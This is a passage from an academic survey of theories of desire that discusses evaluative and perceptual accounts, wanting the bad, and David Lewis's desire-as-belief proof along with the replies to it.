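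On the motivational theory, the radio man wants the radios on, since he is disposed to turn them on. Quinn thought this left something out. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reject his conclusion but lay out the reasoning clearly in *Desires without Guises*, a chapter of the volume that Lauria and Deonna edited in 2017. When somebody acts intentionally, she acts for a reason, and once we know the reason we can see what she saw in favour of the action, even if we think it a bad reason. Nora's desire for tea explains her walk to the kettle in this way, and not just as a draught explains why a door slammed. But if her desire were only a disposition to do whatever gets her tea, we would learn from it that she will go to the kettle, but not what she sees in going. If all desires were only dispositions, we would all be as baffling as the radio man. So Quinn thought a desire must also include some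 kind of evaluation of the thing as good.

According to Lauria and Deonna, Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich go further, claiming that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios because he sees no good in it. This doesn't follow from what Quinn's case shows about explanation, since someone could accept that the man wants the radios on but deny that this desire makes sense of his behaviour.

Döring and Eker reply that the radio man may well have a desire, only a pointless one. When he walks across the room and turns on a radio, we understand the walk as a way of getting the radio on. We are puzzled that anyone would have this goal for its own sake, as people have the goal of being healthy or free from pain. They add that supplying an evaluation does not help. Suppose the radio man believes that it is good in itself for radios to be on, or that it seems so to him whenever he sees one that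 is off. He is no easier to understand, and perhaps harder, because the evaluation is bizarre too.

That seems right if we add only that the thing seems good, without saying in what way. It is less convincing against Anscombe, who thought we can keep asking "What's the good of it?" until the answer names some particular respect in which the thing is desirable. If the radio man told us that he loved the click of the switch, we would be less baffled. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, borrows an example from a children's book. Frances, a young badger, likes her lunch to "come out even". She takes bites of sandwich, pickle and candy bar and sips of milk in turn, adjusting the size of the bites so that everything runs out together. She could give no reason for thinking this worthwhile, yet she does not baffle us as the radio man does. Hawkins says that Frances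 sees something good in her ritual, but also that she enjoys it, and a hedonic theorist would answer that the enjoyment is the whole difference between her and the radio man.

Quinn's description also leaves out facts that bear on whether the man wants anything. If the urge keeps wrecking his plans and he feels that turning on radios is something that happens to him, he has a compulsion, and Döring and Eker doubt that he is pursuing a goal. But he might instead set aside Saturdays for it and carry spare batteries. Döring and Eker suggest that a desire, unlike a compulsion, disposes a person to form long-term intentions, fit them into other plans and adopt general policies. If they are right, a motivational theorist can say what the radio man lacks without mentioning goodness. Philosophers still use the case, as Patrick Butlin does in writing about AI systems. It refutes the idea that a brute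 tendency to do something is enough for wanting to do it, but it does not settle what else wanting requires.

### Desires as appearances

If a desire is an evaluation, it might be a belief, as Alex Gregory argues, or something more like a perception. McCormack (2023) compares the two views and says they have the same basic motivation. The comparison with perception appeals to many philosophers because people want things they are sure are bad.

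Dennis Stampe gave the perceptual version its modern form in *The Authority of Desire* (1987). In his view, to want something is to be in a kind of perceptual state in which it seems that the thing would be good. Oddie developed a similar theory in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both had in mind something closer to a man's looking like Mikhail Gorbachev than to simply seeing white light. Such a perception combines a lot of information, and the man can look like Gorbachev even to someone who knows he is somebody else.

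An appearance can persist after we learn that it is false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Desires often persist in the same way. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, imagines Tom, who wants a slice of a rather dry cake because of its lavish chocolate coating. A scientist alters him so that touching the chocolate will hurt and cancel any pleasure, and tells him so. Tom believes this and no longer thinks there is anything to be said for eating the cake, but when he looks at the chocolate he still feels drawn to it.

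Gary Watson described a darker case. A mother is bathing a baby who will not stop crying, and in a moment of exhaustion she wants to drown it. She does not think that this would be good. If wanting to do it were believing it good, she would hold contradictory beliefs. Hawkins points out that this would make her irrational, when in fact she is tempted. Hawkins also rejects the suggestion that the mother really believes only that relief from the noise would be good. That could be true of some mothers, but this one wanted to drown the baby. On the perceptual view, the act appears good to her for a moment, but she never accepts the appearance. This describes her better than the belief theory can, though many people would hesitate to say that drowning the baby looked *good* to her in any sense.

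Stampe also argued that a person can consistently say, "I believe that it would be good to go to the party, but it doesn't seem good to me," but not, "I want to go to the party, but going doesn't seem good to me." If so, wanting something is more closely connected to its seeming good than to believing it good.

It is hard to deny that the first remark is consistent. Whether the second is inconsistent depends on what "seems good" means. In setting out the argument, the Stanford entry glosses "does not seem good" as "is not wanted", and on that reading the speaker is only saying that she wants to go and doesn't want to go. If the phrase means something more, the second remark looks consistent. A smoker can say that she wants a cigarette and that nothing about it seems good to her without contradicting herself. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, warns against reading too much into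 phrases of this kind. A man can find his dinner indigestible just by having a cramp, without having any impression of its digestibility. Likewise, when we say that someone finds a thing attractive, we may mean only that it attracts him.

Oddie offers a weaker claim about consistency, which is easier to accept. Believing that a course of action is best without wanting to take it is not incoherent, but there is some tension in it, and Oddie thinks the best explanation is that desires represent their objects as good. The tension has other possible explanations, though. There is also tension in believing that one ought to go to the dentist and not going, and nobody concludes that going is a way of representing it as good.

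Oddie also argues from how we learn about value. Our beliefs about colours ultimately come from seeing colours, and Oddie thinks value judgements must likewise come from some experience. This experience can't itself be a belief about value, it must leave open whether the thing experienced really has the value, and anyone who has it must have a desire. Appearances of value would meet all these conditions, so Oddie identifies them with desires. The argument will persuade only those who think value judgements need a source in experience, and some of them may prefer pleasure or emotion to desire.

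Perceptual theorists also disagree about whether goodness is part of a desire's content. On one view it is, and it appears to Nora *that her drinking tea would be good*. On another, the content is just *that she drinks tea*, and the goodness lies in how she represents it. Velleman, who doesn't support the theory, explains the second option by comparison with belief. To believe that it is raining is to regard it as true that it is raining, but the belief isn't a further judgement that it is true that it is raining, since that judgement would require another, and so on for ever. Sergio Tenenbaum (2007), Karl Schafer (2013) and Friedrich all hold that to desire something is to represent it as good in this second way. Friedrich identifies this way of representing with a feeling, so that someone who wants coffee feels a need to have it.

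### Attention and reasons

T. M. Scanlon's account, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), uses reasons where Stampe uses goodness. A person has a desire in what Scanlon calls the directed-attention sense if she keeps thinking of something in a favourable light, because her attention goes insistently to considerations that seem to her to count in its favour. In his example, someone has decided on reflection that she has no reason to replace her computer. Yet she keeps noticing what the new models can do, and each of these things strikes her as a reason to buy one. For Scanlon, her desire is this recurrent tendency to see something as a reason, and it can persist indefinitely even though she firmly believes she has no such reason.

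Scanlon's attention-based theory is the most concrete of the evaluative theories, since it is fairly easy to tell where our own attention goes. It applies naturally only to desires that are active at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends it to standing desires, which it treats as dispositions to have one's attention drawn in this way, and then raises a puzzle. Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her attention goes to news of the game, to chances of getting more news, and to strangers talking about it on the bus. None of this counts in favour of Ohio State's winning, yet this kind of attention seems just as typical of wanting something as the attention to reasons that Scanlon describes. The obvious explanation is that the desire causes both kinds of attention, in which case the desire cannot be the attention to reasons.

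Döring and Eker have a more general complaint against theories on which a desire only presents something as good or as a reason. Quinn's case was meant to show that we can't make sense of what a person does without an evaluation. But when Scanlon explains why someone wants a computer she doesn't need, he says that she doesn't accept the evaluation in her desire. Döring and Eker ask why an evaluation she rejects should make better sense of her buying the computer than a bare urge would. Evaluative theorists disagree on this point. On Döring and Eker's reading, Scanlon thinks that such a desire can't even move her unless she accepts what it presents, whereas Mark Johnston holds that desires can make sense of actions directly, without any belief about value.

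The analogy with perception suggests a reply. If a wall looks red to me, it makes sense for me to think it is red, until I learn that a red lamp is shining on it. In the same way, if the computer seems worth buying to someone, it could make sense for her to buy it until she decides that it isn't worth buying. If she then buys it anyway, we can see what drew her, but she can't defend the purchase. That is a fair description of weakness of will, and it makes her easier to understand than the radio man, who sees nothing good in turning on radios.

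### Wanting what is bad

Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that people often want things they think are worthless or bad, and want them for that reason. Döring and Eker give an everyday example. During a business meeting, you remember a joke that would be out of place, would deeply offend some of those present, and isn't even funny. You still want to tell it, though not enough to do it.

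Velleman imagines a man driven to despair by some great disappointment, who stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, which strikes him as just as absurd as any other project. If smashing plates seemed like a good thing to do in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it. Velleman says the same of Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who cries "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought that we could understand this if Satan saw some good in evil, such as the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Velleman objects that her Satan is then only pursuing liberty and glory, and is a lover of the good who has chosen unusual means.

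Velleman bases these examples on a theory of why desire can be perverse when belief can't. Believing, assuming and fantasising all involve regarding something as true. Only belief is a judgement, because only belief is an attempt to get the truth right. Someone who assumes a thing for the sake of argument, or daydreams about it, isn't trying to do that. Wanting, wishing and hoping all involve regarding something as *to be brought about*. Velleman allows that we can call this regarding it as good. But wanting would be a value judgement only if it were also an attempt to get right what really is to be brought about, and he sees no evidence that it is. Wanting differs from wishing in that we want only what seems attainable, so he concludes that desire aims at the attainable rather than the good.

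He supports this with a test. Anyone can assume for the sake of argument that "I am five inches taller than I really am", but nobody can believe it, because anyone who understands it can see that it is false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, nobody could want something under the description "bad". People do want things under that description, so desire does not aim at the good.

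This is a strong argument against treating desires as judgements, but it works less well against treating them as appearances. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines can look unequal to someone who recognises that they are equal, although she can't also believe that they are unequal. Similarly, a perceptual theorist can say that telling the joke seems good to you even though you know there is nothing good about it. Satan and the despairing man are harder for the theorist to explain, because they are drawn to things because those things are bad. The illusion offers no parallel, since recognising that the lines are equal isn't what makes them look unequal.

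A defender could insist that something about smashing the plates must seem good to the despairing man, whatever he says about it. But the motivational theorist made the same move about the father at the school meeting, and it has the same problem here. If wanting a thing is enough to prove that it seems good to the person who wants it, then we learn nothing about people from the claim that they want only what seems good to them.

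Replacing goodness with reasons may help. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good, the thesis that we desire to act only in ways we believe to be good in some way, from what he calls the guise of reasons, the thesis that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have a reason to act. He notes that Velleman seems to accept something like the latter. Velleman says that the despairing man smashes plates partly on the grounds of his despair, and that he can care about doing what makes sense in that mood without caring about the good. This may not rescue an evaluative theory of *desire*, since Velleman is describing the man's reasons for acting, and he thinks that a desire by itself justifies no more, from the agent's point of view, than a fantasy does. That claim seems too strong. If a person suddenly wants to go for a stroll and has nothing else to do, going makes sense in a way that it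 doesn't for someone who merely daydreams about it.

### Toddlers and rats

Velleman also objects that a small child wants things long before she has the concept of something being worth wanting. Adults could hardly teach her this concept, he says, except by disciplining desires she already has. The Stanford entry raises the same difficulty about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats and be near other rats but don't seem to represent anything as good. If a rat can want things without seeing them as good, defenders of the view need to explain why people would be different.

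Young children seem to want things without having beliefs about goodness. This is plainly a problem for the view that a desire is a belief about goodness, but it is less clear whether it is a problem for the perceptual version. Döring and Eker, who oppose the perceptual version, concede that it avoids the problem, because a thing can seem good to a creature that has no beliefs about goodness. Hawkins, who is sympathetic to it, disagrees. Seeing that there is a candy bar in the lunchbox takes the same concepts as believing that there is one. So if wanting the bar is like seeing it as good, it requires the concept *good*, which a toddler who can hardly speak may lack even though she wants many things. Shaw makes a similar objection to Scanlon. If the appearance of a reason makes sense of an action only in someone who has the concept of a reason, then an adult's desire for ice cream helps make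 sense of her choosing it but a young child's does not, and it is hard to see why they should differ.

Hawkins's solution is to give Gloria a proto-concept, a simpler capacity to represent things than what philosophers usually mean by having a concept. Developmental psychologists have found evidence of such capacities in children under two. Hawkins accepts that newborns have no desires in this sense, only drives and reflexes, because they can't yet single out an object and focus on it. But it is hard to say what makes a toddler's proto-concept one of *goodness*. If the only evidence for it is that Gloria reaches for the candy and enjoys it, then saying that she sees the candy as good adds nothing to what motivational and hedonic theorists already say about her.

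A theorist who puts the goodness in the manner of representing has another reply, since on that version Gloria needs only the concept of the candy to want it. Shaw prefers to appeal to biological function. On this account, basic desires, such as the desire for something sweet, attune a creature to its reasons for acting because the mechanisms that produce them have that function, so the child doesn't have to think about reasons. The account resembles Millikan's, and a double of Nora assembled by lightning would be as much of a problem for it.

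Döring and Eker warn that if small children and animals have no concepts at all, this objection also counts against the ordinary assumption that desires are attitudes to propositions. The objection is fairer if it relies, as Hawkins's version does, on the fact that a child can think about candy before she can think about goodness. Gregory is editing the forthcoming *Routledge Handbook on the Philosophy of Desire*, which includes a chapter on animals, Veit and Browning's *Animal desire* (2026).

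### Wanting without a verdict

Some desires involve no opinion about the value of the thing desired. Thomas, for example, is reading a philosophy paper and wants to go to the kitchen in a while to make coffee. Döring and Eker think it implausible that he believes going to the kitchen is good. He believes it is a way to get coffee, which is a different belief. Nobody has asked him whether going would be good, though he might well agree that it would be if someone did.

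Their other example is Pauline, a devoted filmgoer, who badly wants to see a new French film. It is the director's first, critics either love it or hate it, and several recent French films have struck her as dreadful. If this one is good, she will be glad she went. If it is bad, she will think the evening a terrible waste, and having found out whether it was good will be no consolation. She has no idea which it will be, so she suspends judgement on whether seeing it would be good. Döring and Eker say seeing it doesn't *seem* good to her either. If anything, it seems ambivalent.

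This is less clear than they suggest. A lottery ticket can seem worth having to someone who has no idea whether it will win, and a chance of seeing a masterpiece might likewise seem good to Pauline even though the film itself might not be good. If going to the cinema seemed to her no better than staying at home, her strong desire to go would be puzzling. Thomas is a better counterexample to the belief theory than to the perceptual one, because the perceptual theorist can say that going to the kitchen strikes Thomas as a good idea. But Thomas isn't thinking about most of what he wants, and nothing seems good to him while he is asleep. A perceptual theorist therefore has to say that a standing desire is a disposition for the thing to seem good. Döring and Eker reply that if this disposition is never triggered all afternoon, Thomas has wanted something all afternoon without evaluating it. This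 is true, but the theorist gives up little by admitting it. The hedonic theorist makes the same concession when he says that a sleeping person is only disposed to feel pleasure.

They also argue that a thing can seem good to someone who doesn't want it. In their example, Pollyanna, the heroine of a 1913 novel who manages to be glad about everything, gets six years in prison for a milk theft she didn't commit. She looks forward to all the reading she will do. They say that prison seems good to her, but surely she doesn't want to go. A perceptual theorist might answer that what seems good to her is the time to read, and she does want that. If going to prison as a whole really seemed good to her, it isn't so obvious that she wouldn't want to go.

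In another of their examples, you think how good it would have been if Mozart had lived into his late seventies. They count this as a wish and not a desire, since you know that you can do nothing about it. But the same distinction looked awkward in the case of the prisoner whose appeal fails, and a perceptual theorist can reject it. The theorist can then say that the widower wants his wife to have lived more than he wants to have learned the piano because the first seems to him far better. This explanation doesn't require offering him impossible gambles.

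### Which comes first

Someone could accept that whatever we want seems good to us and still think that it seems good *because* we want it. Spinoza thought that we judge things good because we want them. Bernard Williams raised a related objection to the guise of the good. On Orsi's reconstruction in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams held that going from wanting or pursuing something to thinking of it as good takes an "extra step". Nora can simply want the tea, and the thought that it would be good comes later, if at all. This objection is more damaging to the belief theory than to Stampe, who can say that the tea can appear good to Nora without her thinking that it is good. But he then needs some way to distinguish this appearance from the wanting that Williams had already granted.

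Federico Lauria, in his chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, argues for the opposite order. He once wanted a paper plane on a whim, and this becomes a little less puzzling when he tells us that he finds paper planes beautiful. He concludes that a positive evaluation caused the desire and, since nothing causes itself, that the desire can't be the evaluation. If it were, "I want it because it seems good to me" would be as empty as "it is raining because it is raining". The argument isn't decisive, because Lauria's whim is explained by the planes striking him as beautiful, which is more specific than their seeming good. An evaluative theorist can say that their beauty makes having one seem good to him, and that its seeming good is the desire.

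Lauria uses the same argument against the motivational theory. Mary loves the Metropolitan Opera, so she wants to go there, and because she wants to, she is disposed to go. If wanting to go were just being disposed to go, her desire could not explain her disposition. He also imagines that severe depression has taken away all of Romeo's dispositions to act, though Romeo still wants Juliet to fare well. Lauria concludes that evaluations produce desires and desires produce motivation, and that each of the familiar theories mistakes a cause or an effect of desire for desire itself.

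Lauria proposes that to want something is to represent it as what ought to be. This is the "ought" in "cancer ought not to exist", which places no duty on anyone in particular, unlike the "ought" in "you ought to keep your promise". Like Tenenbaum, Lauria is describing how a desire represents its object, not what it represents, so a person can want to live in New York without having any beliefs about how the world should be. He thinks his proposal explains two things that an evaluative theory leaves unexplained.

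One of Lauria's objections to the evaluative view concerns direction of fit. A belief is satisfied exactly when it is correct, because both require only that it be true. But someone can be right to want something and never get it, or wrong to want something and get it anyway. Lauria thinks that evaluations are like beliefs in this respect, since an evaluation is correct when the thing really is good, while norms are like desires. If Sam ought to keep his promise and breaks it, the fault is in what Sam did, not in the norm. He adds that the motivational theory also has trouble with satisfaction. Romeo wants to see Juliet and means to write to her, but runs into her in Venice by chance. His desire is satisfied even though he did nothing to bring the meeting about.

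The other is that a desire seems to end when a person believes that it has come true. If Sam is standing in front of Niagara Falls and says that he wants to see Niagara Falls, his companion will be puzzled. He may want to go on seeing them, but that is a different desire. Evaluations don't end in this way. A person can be happy that her friend is on her side, and she could hardly be happy about it unless she believed it. Norms, according to Lauria, do end like this, because it is odd to say that Sam ought to answer the question now and that he has just answered it. (Oddie denies that desires always die when their objects come true, and an evaluative theorist who agrees with him has nothing to explain here.)

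Lauria is right that questions and promises are over once somebody has dealt with them. But prisoners ought to have enough to eat even in a prison where they already do. If norms of what ought to be can still hold after they are fulfilled, they don't explain why desires can't. The proposal also seems too solemn for many of the things people want. When a man who knows better wants a fourth drink, it is easier to believe that the drink looks good to him than that it strikes him as how things ought to be. Lauria can reply that the man need have no such thought, since the "ought" belongs only to his way of representing the drink. But Velleman had already granted that to want something is to regard it as to be brought about, and he thought this described only the desire's direction of fit, with no evaluation in it. To have a rival theory, Lauria needs "as what ought to be" to mean more than that,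 and the more it means, the less plausible it is that the man represents the drink that way.

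## Desire as a belief that something is good: Lewis's proof of 1988 and the answers to it

The mother at the bath, the man smashing plates and the toddler all count against the view that to want something is to believe it good. A defender could reply that the mother and the man are irrational and that the toddler is too young to be rational or irrational. The defender would then claim only that a fully rational person wants things exactly as much as she believes them good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that even this weaker claim cannot be true.

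Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) begins with a department that must choose between hiring Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, and Meane, who is Neiss's opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. This belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire for Neiss's company, and others are cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people too. His opponent can accept this and say that your cold desire just is your belief that hiring Meane would be good, which is the answer Lewis set out to refute.

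### The proof

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job. Let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good for Meane to get the job. P(A) is how confident you are that A is true, and V(A) is how much you want it to be true. To keep things simple, Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing, so that an outcome is worth either 1 or 0. The thesis he attacks says that for any proposition A and any rational person,

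V(A) = P(Å).

If you are 70 per cent confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you want Meane to get it to degree 0.7.

The proof uses two ideas from decision theory, conditional probability and expected value. The conditional probability P(Å given A) is P(A and Å) divided by P(A), the share of A's probability that falls on cases where Å is true too. It is also how confident of Å a rational person becomes if she learns A and nothing else. V(A) is the value you should expect the world to have, given A. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible world where A is true by that world's probability given A, and add up the results. If three quarters of A's probability falls on worlds worth 1 and the rest on worlds worth 0, V(A) is 0.75.

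The conflict then arises as follows:

1. The thesis applies to you both before and after you learn that Meane got the job. Beforehand, you want this to degree P(Å). Afterwards, you want it to degree P(Å given A).
2. Learning A doesn't change V(A). V(A) is an average over worlds in which A is true, so you have already assumed A in working it out. Provided that each world keeps its value, the average stays the same.
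3. So P(Å given A) = P(Å), for every rational person at every time.
4. But a person whose beliefs satisfy this equation can learn something, and respond to it rationally, and end up with beliefs that don't.

Philosophers call step 2 Invariance.

For step 4, suppose you know neither whether Meane got the job nor whether it would be good, and think the four combinations equally likely. Then a colleague who knows the result, and whose judgement you trust completely, tells you that if Meane didn't get the job, the department made a mistake. So A or Å is true, or both are. This rules out only the case in which the department was right to reject Meane, and leaves the other three equally likely.

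| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the thesis, your desire that Meane got the job now has degree 2/3. If you then learn that Meane did get it, the degree under the thesis falls to 1/2, although by step 2 learning this should make no difference. You could avoid the conflict only by refusing to learn from your colleague in the normal way, and Lewis thought it better to give up the thesis.

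Trusting the colleague less doesn't help. If the probability of the last case falls only to 1/10, the others rise to 0.3 each, so P(Å) is 0.6 and P(Å given A) is still 0.5. Lewis's original proof used uncertain evidence of this kind and needed some sophisticated algebra. He gave the shorter argument in *Desire as belief II* (1996), as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*. They add that claiming only that V(A) and P(Å) are roughly equal wouldn't help, because the gap can be large and either value can be the larger one.

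### Counting only the cases in which it happens

Suppose the colleague had said instead that if Meane *did* get the job, the department made a mistake. That rules out the first case in the table. P(Å) is now 1/3, because Meane may not have got the job even though it would have been good if Meane had. So the thesis implies that you want, to degree 1/3, that Meane got the job, though you are certain that if Meane got it, the department made a mistake. This seems wrong even without the proof. When we decide whether to hope for something, we should consider how good it would be if it happened, and ignore whether it would have been good in cases where it doesn't happen.

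Huw Price's revision, in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), does this. It says that

V(A) = P(Å given A).

This gives 0 in the case just described. In the original case it gives 1/2 both before and after the colleague speaks, and still 1/2 if you then learn that Meane got the job, because assuming A a second time changes nothing. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't apply to it.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's 1996 answer to Price. Since every world is worth 1 or 0, the worlds worth 1 can be collected into a single proposition, G, that something objectively good happens. Price's equation then becomes V(A) = P(G given A), and everyone wants each thing exactly to the degree that it makes G likely. Lewis did not try to refute this, but said it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism because it gives all rational people the same ultimate desire and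 lets them disagree only about what would satisfy it. The anti-Humean he had in mind allows that two rational people with the same evidence could want different things.

Campbell objects that the equation leaves open whether G is the same for everybody, so each of us might have our own. That is correct, but it weakens the case against Hume. If G can vary between people, we need some reason to think that it is about what is good and isn't simply a description of what each person most wants. A follower of Hume could accept the equation if G were only such a description.

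### Letting "good" change its meaning

In Lewis's thesis, Å is the same proposition no matter who is thinking about it or what she has learned. Hájek and Pettit suggest dropping this assumption. The word "here" refers to a different place when the speaker moves, and perhaps "good" likewise refers to something different when a person's state of mind changes. On one simple view of this sort, "It is good that Meane got the job" means "I approve of Meane's getting the job." When the colleague's remark changes your attitudes, Å stands for a different proposition, and its probability may still match your desire.

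Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. For almost any strength of desire, we can find a proposition whose probability is the same number, but that is no reason to think the proposition is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that even finding a matching number isn't trivial, because a real person may have only a limited range of degrees of confidence. In the table, for example, the three cases have a probability of 1/3 each, so every combination of them has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none has the 1/2 that we need.

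The version about approval has a worse problem as a theory of desire. If believing that something is good is believing that I approve of it, then the belief is true only if I already approve of it, and we have not explained what approving is. Hájek and Pettit have a better example in the word "right". Suppose the right option is the one that produces the most good *as far as the agent can tell*. Which option is right then changes with her evidence, and the definition doesn't refer to her desires, so long as we don't define "good" in terms of desire. But it applies only to things that people can do, not to most of what they hope for.

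Campbell's own defence of the original thesis leads to the same difficulty. He argues that if the thesis is true, P(Å) must already be a conditional probability, namely the probability that things are good given A, so it is a mistake to treat A and Å as independent in the table. He admits that Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability, but answers that this is a different argument and that its soundness is disputed. This answer does little to show that the thesis is true.

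### More than two grades of good

Lewis's simplification about value also causes trouble. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. You are 0.9 confident that it would be good to save Ann. You want both to be saved about twice as much as you want Ann alone to be saved, meaning that you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to the thesis, your confidence that it would be good to save both must then be about 1.8, but no probability exceeds 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, your confidence that it would be good to save any particular one could be at most 1/6. The thesis mistakenly equates how much we want something with how sure we are that it is good.

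Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed something that avoids this. A rational person, he says, wants a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on say that the world is good to degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, then

V(A) = 0 × P(G₀ given A) + 1 × P(G₁ given A) + 2 × P(G₂ given A) + …

If saving Ann alone would bring about a world good to degree 1, and saving both would bring about a world good to degree 2, you can be certain of these facts and want the second outcome twice as much as the first. Like Price, Broome counts only the worlds in which A is true, so Lewis's numbers do not refute his view.

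Broome recommends this thesis to Hume's followers as well as to their opponents, so it doesn't settle what desire is. A Humean can say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and an anti-Humean can deny this. In the equation, the strength of a desire depends on all your beliefs about how good things would be if A were true, and on how confident you are of each, rather than on any single belief.

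### Disputing step 2

Other critics question Invariance. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but also suggests ways around it. One is to use causal decision theory, which measures an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence of. Suppose you would buy a yacht only if your uncle had left you a fortune. You think he probably hasn't, so buying one would probably ruin you. If you then learn that you are going to buy one, you can infer that you have the fortune, and the purchase no longer looks ruinous. On this measure, learning that something will happen can change its value, so step 2 fails. But the case of Ann and Bob still counts against the simple thesis, since saving two people does about twice as much good as saving one.

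Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof may apply only to impossibly idealised agents. The proof does assume an agent who has an exact degree of confidence in everything and learns flawlessly. But the gap in the table, between 1/2 and 2/3, is too large to be explained by small imprecisions, and the people in the table need only do things that we can do.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) examine the relation between facts and values. They describe each possible world by two lists, one of plain facts and one of truths about value, and assume that a person's beliefs about the facts are independent of her beliefs about value. The "before" column of the table fits this assumption. If the person learns only plain facts, her beliefs about value do not change and the thesis is safe. The colleague's remark breaks the independence because it mixes fact with value.

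Plain facts, however, often tell us something about value. If you think the department usually chooses well, hearing that Meane got the job should make you more confident that his appointment is good. Bradley and List say that it is then no surprise if you also want the appointment more, so we should give up Invariance. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound." Lewis's defence was that a fully specified world includes the truth about what is good there, so we can read off its value. He said that he therefore had to value highly a world in which pain is the only good thing and we are all about to suffer for ever. Many people would sooner reject the principle than value that world.

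Bradley and Stefánsson add that Invariance conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis himself was using. Jeffrey measured the value of a proposition by how much we would welcome the news that it is true. If you are almost certain to survive the day, the news that you will survive is hardly worth having, and once you are certain of something its value is neutral. So V(A) changes when you learn A. This makes things worse for anyone who keeps the simple thesis and a fixed Å, because whatever you learned, however wonderful or terrible, your confidence that it was good would have to move to the same neutral figure. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore let the content of claims about goodness shift as a person learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do. They also point out that the move to neutral is an effect of the scale, not a change of mind about which worlds are better.

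The simple thesis therefore faces a serious problem, more because of Ann and Bob than because of Lewis's numbers. If goodness is all or nothing and "good" keeps its meaning, a person's desires can't in general match her confidence that things are good. Identifying the desire with the belief doesn't help, because the two would then have to match in everybody, rational or not. But desires may well match expected goodness, and the perceptual version of the evaluative theory is unaffected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. Lewis's proof depends on a rule for changing one's confidence in response to evidence, and appearances, like that of the Müller-Lyer lines, follow no such rule.

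### Gregory: desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory also holds that desires are beliefs, but beliefs about reasons rather than goodness. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume, he says that to desire to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if you want to buy a scarf today, you believe you have a reason to, perhaps that you lost your old one. The reason need not be moral or strong.

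Gregory leaves Lewis's proof for another occasion. His theory isn't obviously open to it, because on his view how much a person wants to do something varies with how strong she thinks the reason is, not with how sure she is that there is one. But someone can be half sure that she has a very strong reason, and Gregory would then need a way to combine her confidence with the reason's strength, presumably one like Broome's.

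In the theory's favour, Gregory points out that our desires respond to evidence about reasons. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the food, the sights and the weather rather than searching your feelings. He also uses this responsiveness against the perceptual theory. A trailer makes *The King's Speech* look excruciatingly dull to him, but his friends and the critics say it is wonderful, so he wants to see it and makes sacrifices to do so. Testimony changed his desire, though it doesn't normally change how things look. Stampe and Oddie, who compare desire to recognising Gorbachev, might say that the film came to seem worth seeing once he had heard the praise. Gregory replies that if appearances respond to information so readily, it is hard to see how they differ from beliefs.

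Hunger is an obvious difficulty for the view that desires are beliefs, because it seems to be a desire and we get hungry whatever we believe. Gregory divides hunger into a feeling, mostly in the abdomen, and a desire to eat. Either can occur without the other, since we often want dessert when we aren't hungry, and someone keeping a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. On his account, the feeling is not a belief, but it usually gives us what we take to be a reason to eat, and the desire is the belief that we have this reason. This seems right about adults. It is harder to apply to a baby, who has the feeling and roots for the breast but can hardly have thoughts about reasons. Gregory says we can either credit babies and animals with a very minimal grasp of reasons or say that they have only drives, and he suggests that the first may be true of chimpanzees and the second of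 salmon.

Gregory's answer on weakness of will separates wanting from being motivated. Sally knows that she has excellent reasons to give up smoking, but she goes on smoking. Gregory thinks she wants to stop, since it would be incredible if she said she wouldn't prefer to, but she can't get herself to do it. On his account, desires can motivate people as beer can make them drunk, but neither always does. People can also be motivated more strongly than they want something. Amy, a heroin addict who sees very little reason to take the drug, may have a weak desire that moves her far more than it should, a compulsion that is not a desire, or some of each.

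The separation gives the right result in Sally's case, but it implies that the woman who lies in bed believing she ought to visit her mother, with no inclination to go, wants to visit. It also implies that a man who agrees there is something to be said for reading the terms and conditions wants to read them. Gregory can say that the man's desire is very weak, but he can't say this of the woman's if she thinks her reason is strong. He has also defined only desires to *do* things. He expects to treat other desires as desires to bring something about by acting, but that won't easily cover the widower, who has no reason to do anything about his wife's death and still wishes that she had lived.

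### Desires as predictions

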